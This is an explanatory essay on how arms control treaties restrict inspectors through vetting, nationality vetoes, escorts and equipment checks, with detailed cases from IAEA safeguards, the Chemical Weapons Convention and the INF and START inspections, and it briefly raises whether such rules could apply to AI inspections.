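# Inspector vetting, nationality vetoes and escort rules as secrecy safeguards, and their use for AI inspections

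## Why states limit who inspects and what inspectors may see

States that join an arms control treaty usually want a way to check on each other. Satellites and spies do part of that checking from outside. Where they fall short, a treaty can provide for on-site inspection, in which people from another state or an international organisation enter a state's territory or facilities. The inspected state takes a risk by letting them in, because a visitor who can confirm that a hangar holds no banned missiles can also see what it does hold, what condition the equipment is in and where the guards stand.

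Treaties that admit inspectors tend to let the inspected state refuse particular people, escort the team and check its instruments on arrival. Some states have used the right of refusal to exclude whole nationalities. These rules developed with nuclear safeguards from the 1950s and the missile treaties of the late Cold War. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether they could work for inspectors of advanced artificial intelligence.

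### The trade-off between assurance and espionage

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. Two rivals could save the cost of arming by agreeing in advance on whatever outcome the arms race would have produced, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. The inspectors would detect cheating at once, and the other side could respond. In their view, states withhold this access because of everything else the inspectors would learn.

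They work this out in a bargaining model with two states. State B may try to arm, at a cost *k*, and each attempt succeeds with probability λ. State A tries to detect the attempt, and does so with probability τ, which is low if A has only its own intelligence services and higher if B admits inspectors. But admitting inspectors also raises *W*(τ), the value A could expect from a war or an arms race against B, since A now knows more about B's forces. A deal that relies on inspection has to meet two requirements:

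- Transparency: τ must be high enough that B would not gain by cheating in secret.
- Security: τ must be low enough that A would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

In slightly simplified notation, the security requirement is

1 + δ*W*(τ) − *k* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the total value of what the two states are bargaining over, which is worth 1 in each period, with δ as the weight they put on the next period. The left-hand side is the sum of what they could get by leaving the deal. A could use its new knowledge in a conflict. B could shut the inspectors out and arm, which is worth *N* to B if the attempt succeeds and *V* if it fails; the 1 is the value of the period in which B has already accepted A's offer. If those options add up to more than there is to share, no division of the gains keeps both states in the deal. When A's own intelligence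 is too weak to police the deal, an agreement exists only if some level of τ meets both requirements. If inspections reveal nothing of military use, the model always yields a deal, however tempting it is to cheat.

The gap between the two requirements depends on how closely inspectors have to look and on what else is in the building. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Building weapons is a quick, small-scale activity that could happen at any of many military bases and resembles ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors would therefore need to enter all those bases, where they could also see other secrets.

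Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, distinguish technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. Wide use matters because an inspector of a widely used technology also sees parts of many other activities. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology sits in its own plants, and states have accepted intrusive inspection of it. Drones and cyber weapons are also hard to classify as military or civilian, but they are ubiquitous, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for agreements. The same difficulty arises when permitted and forbidden work share a building. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in a factory full of commercial processes unrelated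 to weapons.

There is decent historical evidence that governments reason this way. Between the world wars Britain resisted inspection of its forces, and Coe and Vaynman quote the First Lord of the Admiralty as saying that inspectors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain and other powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards without formal inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, is the most useful case because the inspection terms changed while the rivals and the missiles stayed the same. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections at any time and in any place. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either. Narrower inspections made the treaty acceptable,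 but the Soviet leadership had also come to believe that its generals were hiding incompetence more than military strength.

It is less clear how much of the world's failure to control arms this trade-off explains. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the cases and is little evidence of how much of the spending the trade-off caused. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, two governments have to be open to a deal before the question of proving compliance without espionage arises. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which the New Books Network summarises, looks to domestic politics and finds that leadership changes or unrest can open the way to agreements. Rules about inspectors can help only when governments want a deal but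 fear inspections.

### Where a treaty can limit what inspectors learn

In the model, openness is a single number, but treaty drafters can write rules that affect secrecy and detection differently. A rule is worth having if it reduces what a rival learns by more than it reduces the chance of catching a violation. Drafters can apply such rules at six points. Most of the examples here come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out its inspections.

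1. Who comes. The inspectorate, the body that employs and sends inspectors, proposes names. A person may inspect in a given state only after designation, the procedure that entitles him or her to work there. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, gives a state 30 days after acknowledging the list to refuse anyone on it, with or without a reason.
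2. How many. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, recall the thirty American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty. States bargain over the number of visits too. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.
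3. Who accompanies them. An escort is the host's representative who goes round with the team. Indian law, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, requires an officer to accompany the inspectors, observe everything they do and clear up any ambiguity that arises.
4. What they carry. Inspectors bring approved equipment, instruments that the parties have agreed in advance. Under the Verification Annex the inspected state may examine each item at the point of entry and exclude any that does not match its approved description.
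5. What they record. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids inspectors to make any record of things they learn by accident that have no bearing on compliance.
6. Who reads the report. At least 30 days before the OPCW lets one of its employees see confidential information about a state, it must notify that state, under a further clause of the confidentiality annex.

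A customs officer can open an instrument case and an escort can watch someone write in a notebook, but neither can check what an inspector remembers. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, uses the term "demonstrable control" for the ability to limit what a monitoring method collects and to prove to the other side that the limit holds. A fixed camera allows good control because the parties can agree on its resolution and line of sight, but a human inspector allows little. The host can decide where an inspector walks and for how long, but it cannot control everything she looks at, and confiscating her notes does not remove what she remembers. Expertise increases the risk, because the training that lets a missile engineer recognise a violation also helps her understand whatever else she sees. Rules about notebooks and instruments therefore cannot replace careful choice of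 inspectors.

A host can also limit what inspectors see through managed access, which lets them test compliance while the host covers, removes or keeps out of view secrets unrelated to the treaty. The confidentiality annex requires chemical inspectors to consider the host's proposals for protecting such equipment and information at any stage of a visit. It also requires the agreement for each facility to specify in detail which areas inspectors may enter. The drawback is that a sheet over a machine hides a violation as well as a trade secret. Vaynman argues that better concealment helps an agreement when it protects unrelated secrets and harms it when it protects cheating, and that most methods of concealment do both.

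### Refusing a person, refusing a site

On paper, objecting to a named inspector restricts inspections much less than refusing access to a site. Under the Verification Annex, a refused inspector may not work in that state, but the OPCW proposes someone else and the team keeps its right to unimpeded access to the inspection site. A state may ordinarily object to a designated inspector at any time, but once it has notice of an inspection, it may not try to remove anyone from that team. An objection therefore doesn't stop an inspection as long as enough acceptable inspectors remain. A state that refused nearly everyone would in effect block inspections without refusing access to any site, and the Convention allows the OPCW's Director-General to take such a case to the organisation's Executive Council.

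Vetting means different things depending on who does it. The sender checks its own people for competence and reliability. A government that sends its own officers may also require a security clearance, which is its decision, after investigating a person, that he or she may receive classified information. A clearance protects the sender's secrets and is evidence of the inspector's loyalty to the government that granted it. That loyalty doesn't reassure a rival state receiving the inspector, and may worry it.

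The host's vetting is usually thinner. Under the chemical convention it receives each candidate's name, nationality and rank, with a description of qualifications and professional experience. It can compare these with whatever its own intelligence service knows, and then it says yes or no. It has no right to interview the candidate's neighbours or go through the candidate's bank accounts, as a clearance investigator might. (The confidentiality annex also speaks of "clearance", but there the word means the OPCW's own permission for an employee to handle a state's confidential information.)

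### States inspecting each other, and international inspectorates

How much a host worries about a listed inspector depends a lot on who sent them. Under some treaties the parties inspect each other, with government officers on both sides. Under others the inspectors come from an international body, either one created by the treaty, such as the OPCW, or an existing one, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate founded in 1957.

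*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts who does the inspecting under 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements between 1959 and 2015. The data come from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. The parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties (95%), compared with 53% of those in multilateral treaties. Bodies created by the treaty account for another 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and existing outside bodies for the remaining 21%.

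Using the same data, Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer a practical explanation. Two states can manage to inspect each other, but inspections among hundreds of pairs of states are hard to coordinate. A losing party also finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

The counts are rough and come from a two-day research exercise on AI governance in April 2026. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33 treaties where Chennery and colleagues give 31, and the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists the article introducing the database as still under review. A few miscounted treaties would not close the gap between 95% and 53%. More importantly, a mechanism here is a provision in a text, and the counts don't measure how often anyone uses it. The IAEA alone carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than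 1,300 facilities.

A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice that one state requests because it suspects another of a violation. International bodies run 9 of the 13 challenge inspection arrangements in the data, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters most in adversarial cases. Thirteen is a small number, but their reading is plausible because an accused state has good reason to prefer being inspected by someone other than its accuser.

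Inspectors from a rival state and inspectors from an international body also have different duties. A host presumes, correctly, that a rival's inspectors report to their own government. Vaynman writes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component, and that both governments quietly accepted this as part of the process. An international body's inspectors are not allowed to report home. OPCW inspectors may ask only for information that their mandate requires, and under the confidentiality annex they sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it.

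Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a monitor that reported violations and kept everything else secret would, in principle, remove the trade-off. In practice, both sides have to trust the monitor to do both. A state may doubt that the monitor will report its rival's cheating, or may fear that the rival has placed its own agents on the staff, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s. International officials have a duty of secrecy, but the host has to judge whether each inspector will honor it. The list of inspectors it receives from the OPCW contains few facts to help it decide, and one of them is nationality.

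## Nuclear safeguards: consent to each inspector, 1956 to 1997

The IAEA had rules for submitting inspectors' names to governments more than thirty years before the OPCW existed. Its inspectors carry out safeguards, which are checks that a state has not used civilian uranium or plutonium for military purposes. The IAEA's founding Statute gave states no veto over individual inspectors, but they gained one through the guidelines and agreements that implemented it.

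### From consultation to consent

Under Article XII.A.6 of the IAEA Statute, adopted in 1956, the Agency may send inspectors "designated by the Agency after consultation with the State or States concerned". The Agency has to hear a government's views, but it makes the choice. The same paragraph gives inspectors access at all times to all places and data, and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded material, as far as they need it to account for that material and check compliance. The state may send representatives to accompany the inspectors, but these escorts may not delay or impede them.

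Article VII forbids IAEA officials to take instructions from any government or to disclose confidential information they learn in their work, which would have reassured a wary host. But it also tells the Agency to recruit on as wide a geographical basis as possible, so the staff was bound to include citizens of countries that a given host distrusted.

The Statute alone did not give inspectors access to any plant. *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989), an IAEA study, explains that the Agency cannot apply safeguards in a state without that state's consent, and that joining the Agency does not count as consent. The state has to negotiate and voluntarily enter a separate safeguards agreement. A government that wanted more than consultation about inspectors could therefore ask for it before signing. This probably explains how a duty to consult became a duty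 to obtain agreement, although a state that needed imported uranium or a reactor could hardly insist on any terms it liked.

Governments were already arguing about who the inspectors should be. *The Agency's Inspectors* (1960), a memorandum by the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the Agency, records two rival proposals. One would have allowed only regular IAEA officials to inspect. The other would have let the inspected country, and any country that had supplied the material or equipment, add its own inspectors to the team. A supplier could then have placed its own nominee inside a customer's plant, much as when two states inspect each other.

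The Board put off the decision for a year. In June 1961 it chose to use staff officials as inspectors, appointed by the Director General after the Board approved their applications. A host could not put its own inspector on a team, but the detailed rules that took effect at the same time allowed it to exclude an inspector.

### The rules of 1961 and INFCIRC/153

Those rules, usually called the Inspectors Document, are annexed to *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), a memorandum by the Director General. Under the rules, he writes to the state with the proposed inspector's name, nationality and grade, certifies the person's qualifications and holds any further consultations the state requests. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. It may object then or at any later time, and the rules do not require a reason. The Director General must then propose someone else. If a state keeps refusing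 and he thinks this would impede inspections, he may take the matter to the Board.

The host may also choose where inspectors enter and leave the country, which routes they take and how they travel, so it can keep them away from anything sensitive between the airport and the plant. It ordinarily gets a week's notice of each visit, with the inspectors' names. At first, these provisions were binding only when a particular agreement included them, because the Inspectors Document was a guide for negotiators.

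The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to conclude comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA (Kerr and Nikitin 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). This made a standard text necessary, so the Agency drew up a model agreement and published it as information circular INFCIRC/153.

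INFCIRC/153 is explicit about consent. Under paragraph 9 the IAEA "shall secure the consent of the State to the designation of Agency inspectors". Paragraphs 85, 86 and 89, with the rules on notice, turn that into a procedure:

1. The Director General tells the state in writing the official's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, with any other relevant particulars.
2. The state replies within 30 days, saying whether it accepts the proposal.
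3. The Director General may designate each official whom the state has accepted.
4. The state grants or renews any visa the inspector needs "as quickly as possible".
5. Before a routine visit the IAEA gives notice that includes the inspectors' names. It must give at least 24 hours for the more sensitive plants and stores, and a week elsewhere, though it may make some routine inspections unannounced.
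6. During the visit the state may have its representatives accompany the inspectors, again without delaying or impeding them.

Slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) put paragraph 85 under the heading "Inspectors are approved by the inspected", which is a fair summary.

Despite the 30-day limit, a state can keep an inspector out as effectively by never replying as by refusing, because the Director General may designate only people whom the state has accepted. INFCIRC/153 makes an exception for the start of an agreement, when inspectors have to check the plants' designs and the first inventory of nuclear material. If the two sides cannot complete designation within 30 days of the agreement's entry into force, the IAEA designates inspectors for those tasks temporarily. The designation rules themselves set no penalty for delaying other inspectors.

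Paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153 also lets a state object at any time to an inspector it has already accepted, and the Director General must immediately confirm a withdrawal if the state requests one. The designation paragraphs set no cut-off for objections, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a host can read the names in an inspection notice and then object to one of them.

Under paragraph 9, if a state repeatedly refuses inspectors and thereby impedes inspections, the Director General can refer the case to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". The text doesn't define that action, but other paragraphs indicate how far it could go. The Board may call on a state to take a step that the Board considers essential and urgent. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, it may report the state to the UN Security Council, which alone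 can issue binding demands. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, pointed out that the Agency has no power of its own to compel a state to accept an inspection.

Refusals count as abuse only if they are repeated and impede inspections. A state may stay below that threshold but still weaken inspections by rejecting only the most capable specialists and accepting enough others to fill the teams. Rafael Grossi, as Director General, later condemned Iran's removal of experienced enrichment experts but called it "formally permitted".

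A smaller pool of inspectors matters because some plants need a lot of inspection. INFCIRC/153 doesn't cap the size of a team. It caps the total time inspectors may spend on routine inspections in a year. For plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, other than reactors and sealed stores, the ceiling in person-days is

30 × √E

where E is the amount of nuclear material in the plant or passing through it each year, whichever is greater, in a unit that for plutonium equals its weight in kilograms. A plant that processes 400 kilograms of plutonium a year has a ceiling of 30 × 20, or 600 person-days. The cap protects the host from more intrusion than the IAEA can justify, but a state that has accepted few inspectors makes those days harder to staff.

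Hosts could also protect secrets by limiting what inspectors saw instead of rejecting particular inspectors. INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" and the plant's records. If a state considers some design information especially sensitive, the IAEA must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises and leave it there. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat add that a country may ask for a special accounting area, known as a black box, around a commercially sensitive part of a plant. Routine inspections normally exclude this area, and inspectors check what goes in and what comes out. These measures apply equally to inspectors of any nationality, and they don't deprive the team of anyone's expertise.

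### How states used the right before 1997

The rules allowed governments to refuse inspectors because of their nationality, language or political bloc, but there is little public evidence of how often they did so in these years. This is partly because a government could reject every citizen of a rival alliance, or everyone who didn't speak its language, by declining one name at a time without explanation. The IAEA could then only infer what the individual refusals had in common. The Board was certain to learn of them only if the Director General judged that they impeded inspections and referred the case.

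There is better evidence that governments cared about inspectors' nationality. The Inspectors Document listed nationality first, after the name, among the facts the IAEA had to disclose about an inspector. In 1960, Board members argued over the two proposals on who should inspect and over how to apply the principle of fair geographical distribution to the inspectorate. They would have had little reason to argue over these if they didn't care where inspectors came from.

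Even so, inspectors working for an international agency could visit sites that their nationality would have closed to them under a bilateral arrangement. North Korea, for example, let IAEA inspectors collect samples at its nuclear sites in the early 1990s but would almost certainly have kept an American team out, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. States seem to have accepted the IAEA as an institution while keeping the right to reject individual inspectors.

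The paperwork involved in seeking consent is easier to estimate than the number of refusals. In 1996 the IAEA expected to have trained about 100 inspectors by the end of September in environmental sampling, the collection of traces that can reveal undeclared nuclear work. It had recently sent a questionnaire to every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement in operation, 59 states and two regional bodies. Making all 100 inspectors available in all 59 states would have required 5,900 acceptances. No agency needs to send everyone everywhere, but the example illustrates how much paperwork the rule could create even if no government objected.

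### Inspectors in the centrifuge halls

Secrecy was an especially serious problem at uranium enrichment plants. These plants increase the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same process can make reactor fuel or, taken further, material for a bomb. Centrifuge plants do this with fast-spinning machines linked in groups called cascades. Companies and governments guarded the design of the machines because it was commercially valuable and because another state could use it to build its own plant.

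When the IAEA tried to inspect the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, the operators would not let its inspectors into the cascade area. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the Agency's negotiators recalls that inspectors could work outside the halls. From there, he says, they could not give assurance that nobody was diverting material or enriching it to a higher level. Treating the cascade area as a black box was not enough, because a serious violation could occur inside the area that the operators most wanted to hide.

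Disputes of this kind, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a model safeguards approach for centrifuge plants for more than a decade, according to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017). The project brought together the six holders of the technology and two inspectorates, the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body. It was created in November 1980, according to *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* by Menzel (1984), then at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to PNNL's interview, the six were the United States, Japan, Australia and the three partners in the enrichment company Urenco, which were Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands.

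Those three partners repeatedly failed to agree on a common position in the first year, according to Walker's account, which is based on documents released by the American, British and German governments. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own inspection arrangement for Almelo against their partners' wishes. Dutch terms might have let inspectors see jointly owned technology that Britain and West Germany also had an interest in protecting.

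The solution was limited-frequency unannounced access, under which inspectors may enter the cascade areas a small number of times without warning and do the rest of their work outside. Menzel reports that after two and a half years of study the participants judged this the best approach for commercial centrifuge plants in NPT states. The lack of warning makes up for the small number of visits, because an operator who rearranged a cascade to make bomb material could not know when an inspector would next enter.

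The project concluded on 4 February 1983, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, a conference paper on measurements at the cascades. The paper adds that the approach kept the risk of revealing sensitive information low and should apply equally to all holders of the technology. Equal treatment mattered commercially because an operator that opened its cascade halls while a competitor kept its own shut would have borne the risk of a leak alone.

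These were limits on how often and where inspectors could go. The plants came under agreements modelled on INFCIRC/153, so hosts controlled who went in by using the ordinary rules on designation. Excluding nationalities would have been an awkward way to protect a centrifuge, because an inspector from a country with its own centrifuges might recognise a commercial secret, and one from a country without them might take home knowledge that helped to spread the technology. For weapon designs, the IAEA later had the simpler option of giving some tasks to citizens of states that already had the bomb.

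Unannounced access also makes prior consent more useful to both sides. The host has no time to investigate an inspector who arrives without notice, so it will want to vet her beforehand. The inspectorate cannot make a surprise visit if it must first find an inspector the host accepts and then wait for a visa.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it near research sites that the IAEA was already inspecting. The Agency responded with a reform effort called Programme 93+2, which included greater use of inspections without notice. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996), a report by the Director General, also proposed simpler designation procedures, on the grounds that they would help the Agency deploy its inspectors more efficiently.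 The IAEA could not make this change alone, because the agreements that states had signed required their consent to each inspector. It needed a new legal instrument, which each state would have to accept separately.

The Board approved the text of that instrument, the Model Additional Protocol, in 1997. Under Article 11, once the IAEA notifies a state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector, the official counts as designated for that state unless it rejects him or her within a fixed period. A government can therefore no longer keep an inspector out by not replying. In the earlier illustration, the Agency would still have to send notices for 100 inspectors to 59 states, but only states that objected would need to reply.

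Under INFCIRC/153, states were to issue inspectors' visas quickly, but there was no deadline and no rule on how many journeys a visa should cover. Article 12 of the protocol requires multiple-entry visas for inspectors who need a visa, and sets a deadline for issuing them. An inspector who already holds one can travel at short notice, without an application that would warn the host of a visit.

The protocol gives inspectors wider access, and in return states got assurances about secrecy. In their preambles, the versions published by the Vatican and the UK government (2024) restate the Agency's duty to take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. Both versions also commit the Agency to keeping the frequency and intensity of its activities to the minimum needed for stronger safeguards.

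A state may still reject a proposed inspector without explaining why, and may still ask the IAEA to withdraw one it accepted earlier. The new default counters neglect and quiet obstruction, which may have been the larger problem in practice, but it does not stop a government that is determined to refuse.

A state can use that right to exclude whole nationalities, as American law illustrates. A 2006 section of the U.S. Code, *IAEA inspections and visits*, bars citizens of any country that Washington has determined to be a supporter of terrorism from entering the United States to inspect under the protocol. It also requires US government personnel to accompany IAEA inspectors at all times. The protocol contains no list of excluded nationalities, so the United States has to reject each such inspector individually before the deadline, or the person counts as designated.

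## American and Soviet inspectors under the INF and START treaties, 1987 to 2009

A government that accepts IAEA inspectors can reject any of them without giving a reason. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up most of that right in the INF Treaty and START I, even though they had far more to fear from each other's inspectors. START I, signed in 1991, cut their long-range nuclear weapons and lasted until December 2009.

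The Soviets had little doubt that some American inspectors had experience studying their armed forces. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first head of the American On-Site Inspection Agency, had been US Army attaché in the Soviet Union, a post whose duties include studying the host's armed forces. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), an official history completed in 1993, mentions several other former attachés among the agency's officers.

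### The lists and the grounds for refusal

The INF Treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), required each side to hand over three lists within a day of the treaty's entry into force on 1 June 1988: inspectors who would make short visits, inspectors who would live beside a missile factory, and aircrew. All inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them, so a nationality veto would have excluded everyone.

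START I's rules appear in FAS's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, which calls the resident inspectors "monitors". The host received each person's full name, date and place of birth and, if available, passport number. The IAEA also gives its hosts an official's qualifications and grade.

| | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting inspectors | Up to 200 names. The host "shall inform" the other side of its agreement to each. | Up to 400 names. The host may refuse only someone under indictment on its territory, or someone it has convicted or expelled. |
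| Resident monitors | Up to 200 names. The host may refuse anyone it finds unacceptable. | Up to 300 names. The host may refuse anyone it finds unacceptable. |
| Aircrew | Up to 200 names, on the same terms as visiting inspectors. | No limit on names. The host may refuse anyone it finds unacceptable. |

As worded, the INF protocol gave the host no right to reject a visiting inspector when it first read the list. It could later have an inspector removed if it determined that the person had broken the inspection rules, had ever committed a crime on its territory, or had ever been sentenced or expelled. Because the host made that determination itself, it could in principle accuse an inspector of an old crime that no court had examined. START I prevented this by requiring an indictment, a conviction or an expulsion, though breaking the inspection rules remained a ground for removing someone already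 on the list. A host that removed a listed person also had to state its reason.

START I limited how fast the lists could change. Each side could amend them once every 21 days, adding at most 30 inspectors, 25 monitors and 25 aircrew. At that rate, replacing all 400 inspectors would take 14 amendments and about nine months. The host had 20 days to answer each amendment, so it could finish checking one batch of names before the next arrived. The INF protocol's clause on amendments set no minimum interval between them.

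### Why the two rivals accepted narrow grounds

The INF rule allowed inspectors to be refused only on narrow grounds, probably in large part because of the demands of the first summer. In the 60 days from 1 July 1988, American teams were to check 130 Soviet sites. Harahan writes that the agency trained 20 teams for this. Each could have up to ten members, so the plan needed the whole list of 200 inspectors. At least two members of each team had to speak the host's language. If Moscow could have refused anyone, it could have stopped most of the teams by rejecting their Russian linguists, without closing any sites. Washington could have done the same to Soviet teams. Each government both sent and hosted inspectors, so narrow grounds for refusal protected its own inspections but also exposed its bases.

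A free right of refusal would also have excluded the best inspectors most often. Lajoie picked each team leader himself and looked for officers who knew the Soviet Union and whose judgement he trusted, because they would have to settle disputes on the spot. A counter-intelligence service would probably reject such people first. The expulsion rule still gave hosts some protection, since both governments had spent decades expelling diplomats they accused of spying and neither had to readmit one as an inspector. But the host had to have acted against the person before the list of inspectors arrived, and a new suspicion was not enough.

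Resident monitors posed a different risk from visiting inspectors, mainly because they spent longer in one place. Most visiting teams had 24 hours at a site, or up to 32 if the escort agreed. A monitor could spend weeks beside the same missile plant, learning its routines and getting to know its staff. The INF protocol let residents travel up to 50 kilometres from the site for leisure, with the escort's permission. Under START I, their living quarters and most of their offices had the same legal protection as a diplomat's home. The host could not search those rooms, so it had good reason to be selective about who lived in them. Refusing a monitor also did less harm to verification than refusing a visiting specialist, because a permanent watch at a gate did not depend on getting a particular expert there at short notice.

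The change in the aircrew rule fits this explanation. The INF Treaty capped the number of aircrew and gave hosts little freedom to refuse them. START I removed the cap and let hosts refuse aircrew freely, which did the sending country little harm because it could always propose another pilot.

The INF protocol forbade inspectors to disclose what they learned without permission from the state that sent them. This rule could stop an inspector from talking to a newspaper but not from being debriefed by their own country's intelligence service, so the host had to limit what inspectors saw.

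### What the escort controlled

An INF team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival, with the inspectors' names, but did not say where it wanted to go until at least four hours after landing. The host then had nine hours to get it there. That was enough time to lock away papers and cover unrelated equipment, but a cheating host might also use it to try to move something. From landing to departure, the escort had discretion over the inspectors' movements unless the protocol said otherwise.

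At the site, inspectors had no general right to look at everything. They could enter a building or open a container only if it was big enough to hold something the treaty limited, so size determined how much a host had to reveal. Even a banned missile was open only to external viewing and measurement. START I kept this approach and spelled out how the escort should handle objects. The annex in FAS's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects* gives several ways of dealing with a closed container:

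1. Inspectors measure the outside. If the container is too small to hold a treaty item, the inspection of it ends there.
2. If it is large enough, the escort opens it, and inspectors look inside and measure the contents as necessary.
3. If they still cannot tell what is inside, the escort takes the contents out for them to view.

The escort chooses which of these methods to use and may start with a later one. Escorts also choose where inspectors stand to look into a building and where on an object measurements are taken. The annex limits how far a host could abuse these powers. The escort has to demonstrate the answer "to the satisfaction of inspectors", and the viewing place must let them see the whole interior. Inspectors are therefore entitled to an answer, but the host decides how much else they see. This works well for missiles, which are large and have known dimensions.

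The treaties also restricted inspectors' equipment. The INF protocol allowed measuring devices, portable scales, radiation detectors and cameras, although on most visits only the escort could operate the cameras. Other items needed agreement. According to Harahan, the two delegations agreed at talks in Moscow in March 1988 that inspectors could carry a notebook, paper, writing instruments, a flashlight and a hand-held compass. START I covered equipment in Annex 8, which included satellite-navigation receivers. Inspectors used these to confirm that a missile silo was the one they had asked to see, but a receiver can also record the position of anything else on the route. The parties agreed on reference points at the place of entry for testing the receivers.

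Escorts examined the equipment each time it entered the country, with inspectors present. They checked whether any item could perform a function unconnected with the inspection. Under START I, an escort who objected to an item had to explain why, and the team leader could contest the objection. If they still disagreed, both recorded their views in a joint document, but the host could impound the item in the meantime, in storage that neither side could open alone. The inspecting country could take the dispute to diplomats or to the treaty's joint commission, though the inspection might be over before they settled it. START I also normally limited the equipment and supplies on flights bringing monitors to 3,000 kilograms per factory.

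### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty allowed each side to keep up to 30 inspectors at one factory in the other's country, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people near the Urals. The Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where Hercules had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the American missiles the treaty banned. Neither team could enter the plant it monitored. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) reports that 30 Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988, but Harahan's more detailed account gives a first team of 22, arriving on 2 July.

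The Americans needed to be at Votkinsk because the factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the similar SS-25, which the treaty did not ban. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Inspectors had to detect this 20-centimetre difference inside a sealed canister without studying the rest of a modern Soviet missile.

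The treaty let the inspectors patrol the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and watch every exit. They could measure railcars and road vehicles leaving the plant, and pass any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile through an X-ray system called CargoScan, which showed the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could choose a canister and have its end cap opened to look inside.

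Opening eight canisters is a modest check. Suppose a plant ships 100 missiles a year and inspectors pick eight at random. If one of the 100 is banned, they have an 8% chance of finding it. If ten are banned, they have about a 58% chance of finding at least one. The openings could therefore deter large-scale cheating, but the Americans relied on CargoScan to check every suspect railcar. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, equipment and operating procedures, and it was still not working in June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect. Harahan describes its installation and first use as controversial. The United States did not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational until CargoScan was running.

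The American monitors did not see the assembly halls or the workforce, and they saw inside very few SS-25s. But by watching every railcar large enough to carry a missile, they could estimate how many missiles the factory was shipping. The Soviet Union thus gave them a good view of its SS-25 output, which the INF Treaty did not limit. Up to 23 of the 30 Americans at the gate worked for Hughes Technical Services, a subsidiary of the defence contractor Hughes Aircraft. A Soviet official who wanted grounds for finding a monitor unacceptable could easily have pointed to that employment.

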